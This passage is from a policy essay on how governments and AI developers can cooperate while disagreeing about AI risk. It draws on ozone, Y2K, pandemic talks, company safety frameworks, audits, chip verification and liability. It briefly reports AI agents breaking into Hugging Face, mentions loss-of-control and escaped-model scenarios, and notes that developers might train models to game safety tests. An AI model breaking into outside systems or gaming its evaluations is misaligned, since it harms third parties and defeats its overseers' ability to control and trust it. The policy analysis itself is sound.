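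Governments missed their first deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's annex, May 2026. In September they were still discussing which germs it should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). A Brazilian negotiator reported considerable progress after two weeks of talks in November (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The new target is May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

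Even a finished treaty would be hard to enforce, because it gives WHO no power to order a country to do anything. The United States, where several of the largest vaccine makers are based, has left the organisation. Agreeing about the danger has therefore not been enough to settle who gives up what.

### The year-2000 computer fault

Early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. People didn't know how many systems would fail or how much harm this would do, but they knew the date. Groups in the Magdeburg experiments also did well when they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss.

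But the incentives were much better than in those experiments. Suppose a bank thought there was a 20% chance that the fault would cost it $100 million. Spending $5 million on repairs would have made sense whether or not other banks did the same. Some of the harm would have spread to customers and suppliers, and outside pressure helped with that. American regulators made listed companies report on their preparations, and large firms demanded proof from their suppliers. Estimates of worldwide spending ran from $300 billion to $600 billion.

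Little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The United States lost information from some spy satellites for a few days. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated women's ages and gave more than 150 of them wrong results on the risk of Down's syndrome in their pregnancies.

People soon argued about whether the money had been wasted. The Australian economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries such as Italy, and many small businesses and schools, had done little and still had few problems. Defenders of the spending replied that these countries relied less on old, custom-built software and benefited from repairs that others had paid for. Both sides may be partly right, because repairing a bank's accounts could be essential even if replacing every office computer was not. Preventing a disaster also removes the best evidence that it would have happened, which would make successful precautions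 against AI hard to defend.

### What the two successes have in common

Governments were not always certain about the damage when they acted. They had less proof about ozone in 1987 than they have about the climate today, and nobody could say how bad the year-2000 computer bug would be.

In both successes, important parties stood to gain from acting even if others did nothing, and those who held back could expect to lose trade or customers. Engineers could also remove the danger while still giving people working refrigerators and computers. It was fairly easy to check what had been done, by counting tonnes of a chemical or testing a program with a date in 2000.

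Climate change and pandemics lack most of these advantages. Cheaper solar and wind power are giving more countries a selfish reason to cut emissions, which makes climate change a little more like the ozone problem than it was in 1997.

### Where AI differs

AI changes much faster than the ozone problem did. CFCs stayed the same in the thirteen years between Molina and Rowland's theory and the treaty, so a review every four years was frequent enough. Four years ago, ChatGPT had only just been released, and tests written for it would be of little use for assessing today's systems.

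The expected profits from AI are also much larger than those from CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and it could sell the replacements. A company whose whole business is the most capable AI has no comparable product to switch to if a treaty limits capability. Rules that require only testing and oversight would cost it less. If reliable safeguards existed, the company might be able to add them and keep selling its product, much as refrigerator makers switched to a different gas.

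No country expected CFCs to decide a war, but a government that expects this of AI may accept heavy trade losses to keep developing it. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so it can't easily threaten to do so if China rejects an agreement, though it could offer to relax the restrictions if China joins one.

AI also has no agreed measure of danger. The Montreal Protocol multiplies each chemical's tonnage by its power to destroy ozone, so 100 tonnes of CFC-113, which has a factor of 0.8, count as 80. The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computing used to train a model, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less.

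Acting alone is also less useful against AI risk than it was against ozone loss. The United States used almost half the world's CFCs in the mid-1970s, so its own cuts could protect much of the ozone layer. A country that made all its own AI systems safe would still be exposed to a catastrophe caused by somebody else's.

### How much can four cases show?

These four cases are well known, not randomly sampled, so a different selection might suggest different conditions. There are also many possible explanations for only two successes and two failures. If the answers to the first four questions in the opening table were yes or no, each decided by a coin toss, there would be about a 23% chance that at least one question had "yes" for both successes and "no" for both failures.

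Knowing how each case ended can also distort how we describe it. Barrett warns that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight. If the talks had failed, historians might now say that CFCs were too useful to give up. The cases are also not independent, because climate negotiators deliberately copied the ozone approach of a general convention followed by a protocol with limits.

The cases are more useful for testing sweeping claims, because a single exception is enough to refute one. The ozone case shows that governments sometimes accept costly limits before scientists have proved the danger, and climate change shows that they don't always accept them afterwards.

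## Can parties act together without agreeing about the risk?

Some of the governments that agreed to cut CFCs expected to prevent deaths from skin cancer, while others mainly wanted to avoid losing trade. Parties that disagree about the risks of AI may also be able to act together if each has its own reason to accept the same measure.

### One measure, different reasons

Judges can agree that a defendant should go free without agreeing why. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) argued that legal systems often work this way. People settle the case in front of them, give only the reasons they need and leave the deeper principles open. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) also described agreements in which people share an abstract principle, such as freedom of speech, but disagree about what it requires.

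Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI researchers, some of whom worry mostly about present harms and others about future catastrophes. They thought it suited urgent problems that rest on a dispute unlikely to be settled soon. For example, one researcher may want limits on publishing AI research because criminals could use it for scams, and another because it could help someone build a catastrophically dangerous system. Both can support the same limits without agreeing on which danger is greater.

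Stix and Maas support their case with two historical examples. In the 1950s and 1960s, a group of natural and social scientists opposed to missile defences agreed on concrete goals and helped persuade American officials to accept what became the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in 2003 and missed a chance to influence policy together. These examples show that unity can help, but the treaty also spared both superpowers the cost of a race to build defences, so they might have signed it anyway.

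The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, another of Stix and Maas's examples, shows the weakness of vague agreements. Governments with opposing ideologies could adopt it in 1948 because it stated abstract principles and bound nobody. They took until 1966 to agree on treaties that turned it into law, and these took effect only in 1976. Summit declarations on "human control" of AI have the same weakness. Stix and Maas warn against such agreements and recommend agreeing on something specific, such as a certificate that a product has passed named tests.

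Even a specific agreement can break down when circumstances change. Suppose child-safety campaigners and researchers worried about loss of control both support a law that makes companies report dangerous behaviour by their models. The companies then offer to accept the law if it exempts models they use only internally. The campaigners would still get nearly everything they wanted, but the researchers would lose what mattered most to them, so the alliance could split just when it was about to succeed.

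This approach helps parties that fear different harms, but it doesn't stop free riding. Two developers can both want a testing rule, whatever their reasons, and each still prefer that only the other follow it.

### Promises that depend on a test

Parties with different expectations about AI risk can each have a reason to agree to a conditional commitment, which is a promise to take a set measure if a stated event or test result occurs. A developer that doubts AI will soon be dangerous can readily make this promise because it doesn't expect to have to take the measure. A more worried government gets a safeguard in place before the danger arrives.

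OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how a company can set the trigger. OpenAI identifies a way AI could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It then chooses the level of ability at which a model would make that harm much more likely. In biology, OpenAI rates a model "High" if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021, and "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

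Automated tests give a first indication, and outside experts may investigate further. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends a rating and says whether the safeguards are good enough. Senior management decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. OpenAI promised to halt further development of a model rated Critical until it had specified safeguards that would meet the higher standard for that rating.

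OpenAI and Anthropic have kept some of their commitments and loosened others:

| Date | Company | What it did | Effect on its commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models | Created |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to weaken safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without them | Loosened |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Activated stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Kept |
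| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to pause whatever its rivals did | Loosened |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI | Paused some training, then released its first Critical model | Kept, in OpenAI's own judgement |

Under the clause it added in 2025, OpenAI can lower its standards in response to a rival only if it confirms what the rival has done, announces the change, avoids meaningfully increasing the overall risk and remains more careful than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium risk". That older rating took safeguards into account, so the two policies are more alike than their labels make them seem. But the new clause still allows the least careful developer to lower the others' standards.

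In August 2026, OpenAI faced the first real test of its promise to halt when it found that a new model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. It had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls, and OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August. In a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model.

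OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after finding that it might be Critical, and its *Safety overview* (2026) confirms the Critical rating. The company clearly lost time and money because of the commitment. But OpenAI itself decided whether smaller-scale training counted as "further development" and whether refusing 91.5% of those requests was enough.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had also begun rewriting the framework. The people who applied it may have been changing too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

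In a post on the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) says that its original commitments pushed it to develop stronger safeguards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. But its thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished.

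Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed increased competition and a lack of effective regulation for its decision to drop its commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective-action problem in which, if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company abandoned a promise not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change inside Anthropic, thinks such specific commitments were a mistake and that aspirational goals work better.

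Anthropic's reasoning is sound for a developer acting alone, but it shows why rivals can't rely on such promises. A company is most likely to drop a promise when competition makes it hard to keep, which is also when its rivals most need the company to keep it.

Anthropic's policy still promises to delay developing or releasing its most capable models, if necessary, in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a similarly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This second condition is hard to meet. If there were four such competitors and each had an independent 80% chance of providing that evidence, there would be only a 41% chance that all four would. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it doesn't promise to.

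Laws can make these commitments harder to break. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but they can still change a framework if they publish the new version and explain the change. The law therefore does more to stop a company from secretly breaking a promise than from openly weakening it.

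Governments could also set triggers for their own use of AI. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, suggests that certain incidents or signs of misuse should automatically lead to independent review, closer human oversight or suspension. Xavier also notes that there is little evidence so far about how well voluntary company frameworks work.

### Preparing for many possible crises

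Officials don't have to agree on a forecast to use capability-based planning, which Mengesha and colleagues tried on AI in August 2026. The researchers first collect scenarios for four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks that use AI, and cyber attacks that use AI. For each kind, they vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, to produce eight scenarios.

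Raters then consider the abilities a government might need in each scenario, such as shutting down a model or working with other countries. They judge whether each ability would be relevant, whether the government could use it in time and whether anything could replace it. They also score how well it would work and how much harm it might do to others.

One official might use these ratings to favour abilities that help in many scenarios without doing much harm, while another might use them to prepare only for the worst cases. In the pilot, most ways of using the ratings produced nearly the same ranking, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. If a larger study confirmed this, officials could start on those two without first agreeing on an approach.

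The ranking changed when the researchers counted only abilities that could stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions could do so in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a system already in use could do so in 32%, more than any other ability. The pilot was small, so even the broad pattern could change.

Mengesha and colleagues base their case for variety on earlier failures. Britain prepared for an influenza pandemic, but not for a virus that could spread from people without symptoms, as the COVID-19 virus did. In the United States, 12 of the 15 scenarios in a national planning exercise involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards that threat.

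Disagreement about the odds still matters to some extent under their method. By default, every scenario counts equally, so an ability that helps in six scenarios with a 0.1% chance each would rank above one that helps in two scenarios with a 5% chance each, although the government is far more likely to need the second. Officials can give likelier scenarios more weight, but then they have to agree on the odds. Somebody who thinks loss of control is impossible would also see little reason to include eight scenarios about it.

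Better emergency plans are most useful to officials who disagree about the danger but share responsibility for responding to it. They don't give a developer any reason to slow down.

### Letting others see what you do

Even if both developers in the race between A and B were worried, they would pause only if they trusted each other enough. Incident reports, audits and inspections can help build some of that trust.

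*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, a paper from March 2026, finds that companies' published policies cover model testing and accident prevention but contain little about how the companies will work with others if prevention fails. In a crisis, a developer, a cloud company and a government might be discussing their plans with each other for the first time.

The paper proposes a public registry of responses. An independent panel would choose a set of scenarios, and each organisation would record what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. For example, a developer might plan to have a cloud company shut down an escaped model within an hour, while the cloud company planned to wait for a court order. The registry would reveal this conflict before an emergency. A company could also put up money that it would lose if it failed to act as promised.

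In other fields, governments have agreed in advance on how to report or rate incidents. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a common scale for nuclear incidents, so governments don't have to argue about terms while responding to one. Neither system guarantees a quick response. An independent panel found in 2021 that the international alert system had been too slow for COVID-19.

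Incident reporting can also penalize honest companies, because a company that searches carefully for dangerous behaviour will find more of it and may appear worse than one that hardly searches. American aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, pilots and others have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the regulator usually waives penalties for accidental violations that are reported promptly. A reporting system for AI incidents could offer similar protection, though it would have to exclude serious or deliberate wrongdoing.

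Audits check a company's account instead of relying on it. In some circumstances, Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company to review its risk reports. The reviewers see almost everything and publish their views, but Anthropic selects them. The companies that signed the White House accord have also promised to hire outside auditors. Different companies' auditors would need to apply similar standards, because developers' published thresholds still differ and nobody can reliably confirm when a model has crossed one.

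Rival governments need stronger proof. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, explore fitting AI chips with an extra processor that could prove how the chips were used or enforce agreed limits. Two groups of countries that didn't trust each other could each supply one of these processors for every device. The device would lock if the two processors' outputs didn't match, so neither group could cheat through a flaw hidden in its own processor.

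Inspectors would also examine a random sample of finished devices. If they checked one in a thousand and 1,000 devices were compromised, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. If only ten were compromised, the chance would be 1%. Sampling could therefore deter a country from secretly training a very large model, which takes many chips. It would do much less to stop the theft of a finished model, which might require tampering with only one device.

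Seeing each other's conduct helps only parties that would cooperate if they trusted the others. If B thinks the danger is small, an inspection will only confirm that B is racing. Countries would also need to cooperate on design and production before the chip system could help them trust one another.

### Correcting mistakes about what others think

People sometimes fail to act because they underestimate how many others agree with them. In a 2022 study, Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber surveyed 6,119 Americans about climate change. Between 66% and 80% supported each of four major climate policies, but on average people guessed that only 37% to 43% of Americans did.

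In 2024, Peter Andre and colleagues found a similar mistake in a survey of almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. About 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, but respondents guessed, on average, that 43% of others would.

These surveys show that the mistake is common, but they don't show whether correcting it changes what people do. Andre and colleagues tested that on several thousand Americans, who each divided $450 between themselves and a climate charity. Telling people how many Americans tried to fight global warming, or thought that others should, raised the average donation by roughly $10 to $20. The effect was strongest among people who doubted the danger of climate change, so correcting the mistake can change what people do without first changing their minds about the risk.

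Correcting people's beliefs about what others think can have larger effects when fear of disapproval is the main obstacle. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues told young married men in Saudi Arabia how many other men supported women working outside the home. Months later, about 16% of their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the wives of men who had not been told.

There doesn't appear to be an equivalent experiment on AI. Researchers could ask legislators to guess how many voters support independent safety standards, then tell some of them that the Quinnipiac poll found 86% support and see whether those legislators become more willing to sponsor a bill. Publishing the figure might work better than telling each legislator privately, because legislators would then know that their colleagues had seen it too.

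AI companies may not act together even when they know what the others want. In September 2026, the heads of several companies called for a slowdown. Each could see that the others claimed to want one, but their companies did not slow down together. Each company stood to lose more from stopping alone than a Saudi couple risked by being more open about their views.

Learning what the other side thinks can also discourage cooperation. If A wrongly believes that B is worried and will pause, correcting the mistake gives A a reason to race. A mediator would need some idea of whether the parties underestimate or overestimate their agreement before publishing what each side thinks.

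### Making a company bear a risk it doubts

Liability works without correcting anyone's beliefs about the risk. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) examines several ways to compensate people harmed by AI. One is strict liability, which requires a company to pay for harm it causes even if nobody proves it was careless.

Strict liability may not be enough to make developers take precautions if they think harm is very unlikely. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a $1 billion accident at 1%, and a $30 million safeguard would prevent it. By the developer's estimate, the safeguard would save only $10 million on average. But if the law requires insurance and the insurer puts the chance at 5%, a policy without the safeguard will cost at least $50 million. The developer then saves money by installing the safeguard, even if it still thinks the insurer is wrong.

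Companies can also share the cost of accidents through a compensation fund. If an accident at one American nuclear plant causes more damage than the owner's insurance covers, all the operators must contribute. This gives each operator a financial reason to care about safety at the others' plants. Tran discusses similar pooling for AI, but insurers struggle to price unfamiliar risks, and a court in one country may be unable to make a company in another pay. Governments might also have to pay for losses above a certain limit.

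### A developer at 1% and a regulator at 20%

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its new model will cause a disaster costing 100 units, while a regulator puts the chance at 20%. Delaying the model to fix it would cost 5 units and prevent the disaster, so delay is worthwhile if the chance is above 5%. Before any testing, the developer would release the model and the regulator would delay it.

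They agree to use a test that gives a warning for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Their beliefs should then change as follows:

| Test result | Developer's estimate | Regulator's estimate | What each would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 8.3% | 69% | Both would delay |
| No warning | 0.1% | 2.7% | Both would release |

They now agree on what to do after either result, even though they still disagree widely about the danger. Anyone who started with an estimate between about 0.6% and 32% would accept the same rule.

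They would still have to settle who bears the loss from a disaster. The calculation assumes that the developer bears all 100 units. If it bore only 50, then at an estimated risk of 8.3% after a warning, delaying would save it an average of 4.2 units. That is less than the delay's cost of 5 units, so it would prefer to release the model. The developer would have to bear at least 60 units to prefer a delay, so the agreement might need liability or a fine to support it.

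They also need to decide who runs the test and how often. If the developer could test a dangerous model three times and submit only the best result, its chance of passing would rise from 10% to about 27%, assuming the results were independent. The developer might also train the model to do well on the test without making it safer. An outside tester with some unpublished questions would make both kinds of cheating harder.

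Some test results may be unclear, as Anthropic found with biological weapons. If dangerous and safe models are equally likely to produce an unclear result, the developer's estimate should stay at 1% and the regulator's at 20%. So they need to agree in advance whether to release the model, delay it or test it again after an unclear result, and how long a further test may take.

Finally, they must agree on what ends a delay and what could change the rule. The developer might want permission to release the model as soon as a competitor releases a similar one. The regulator might refuse, since a second dangerous model could increase the harm. The regulator gains very little from the rule if the developer can rewrite it after seeing a warning, so any change should apply only to models the developer has not yet tested.
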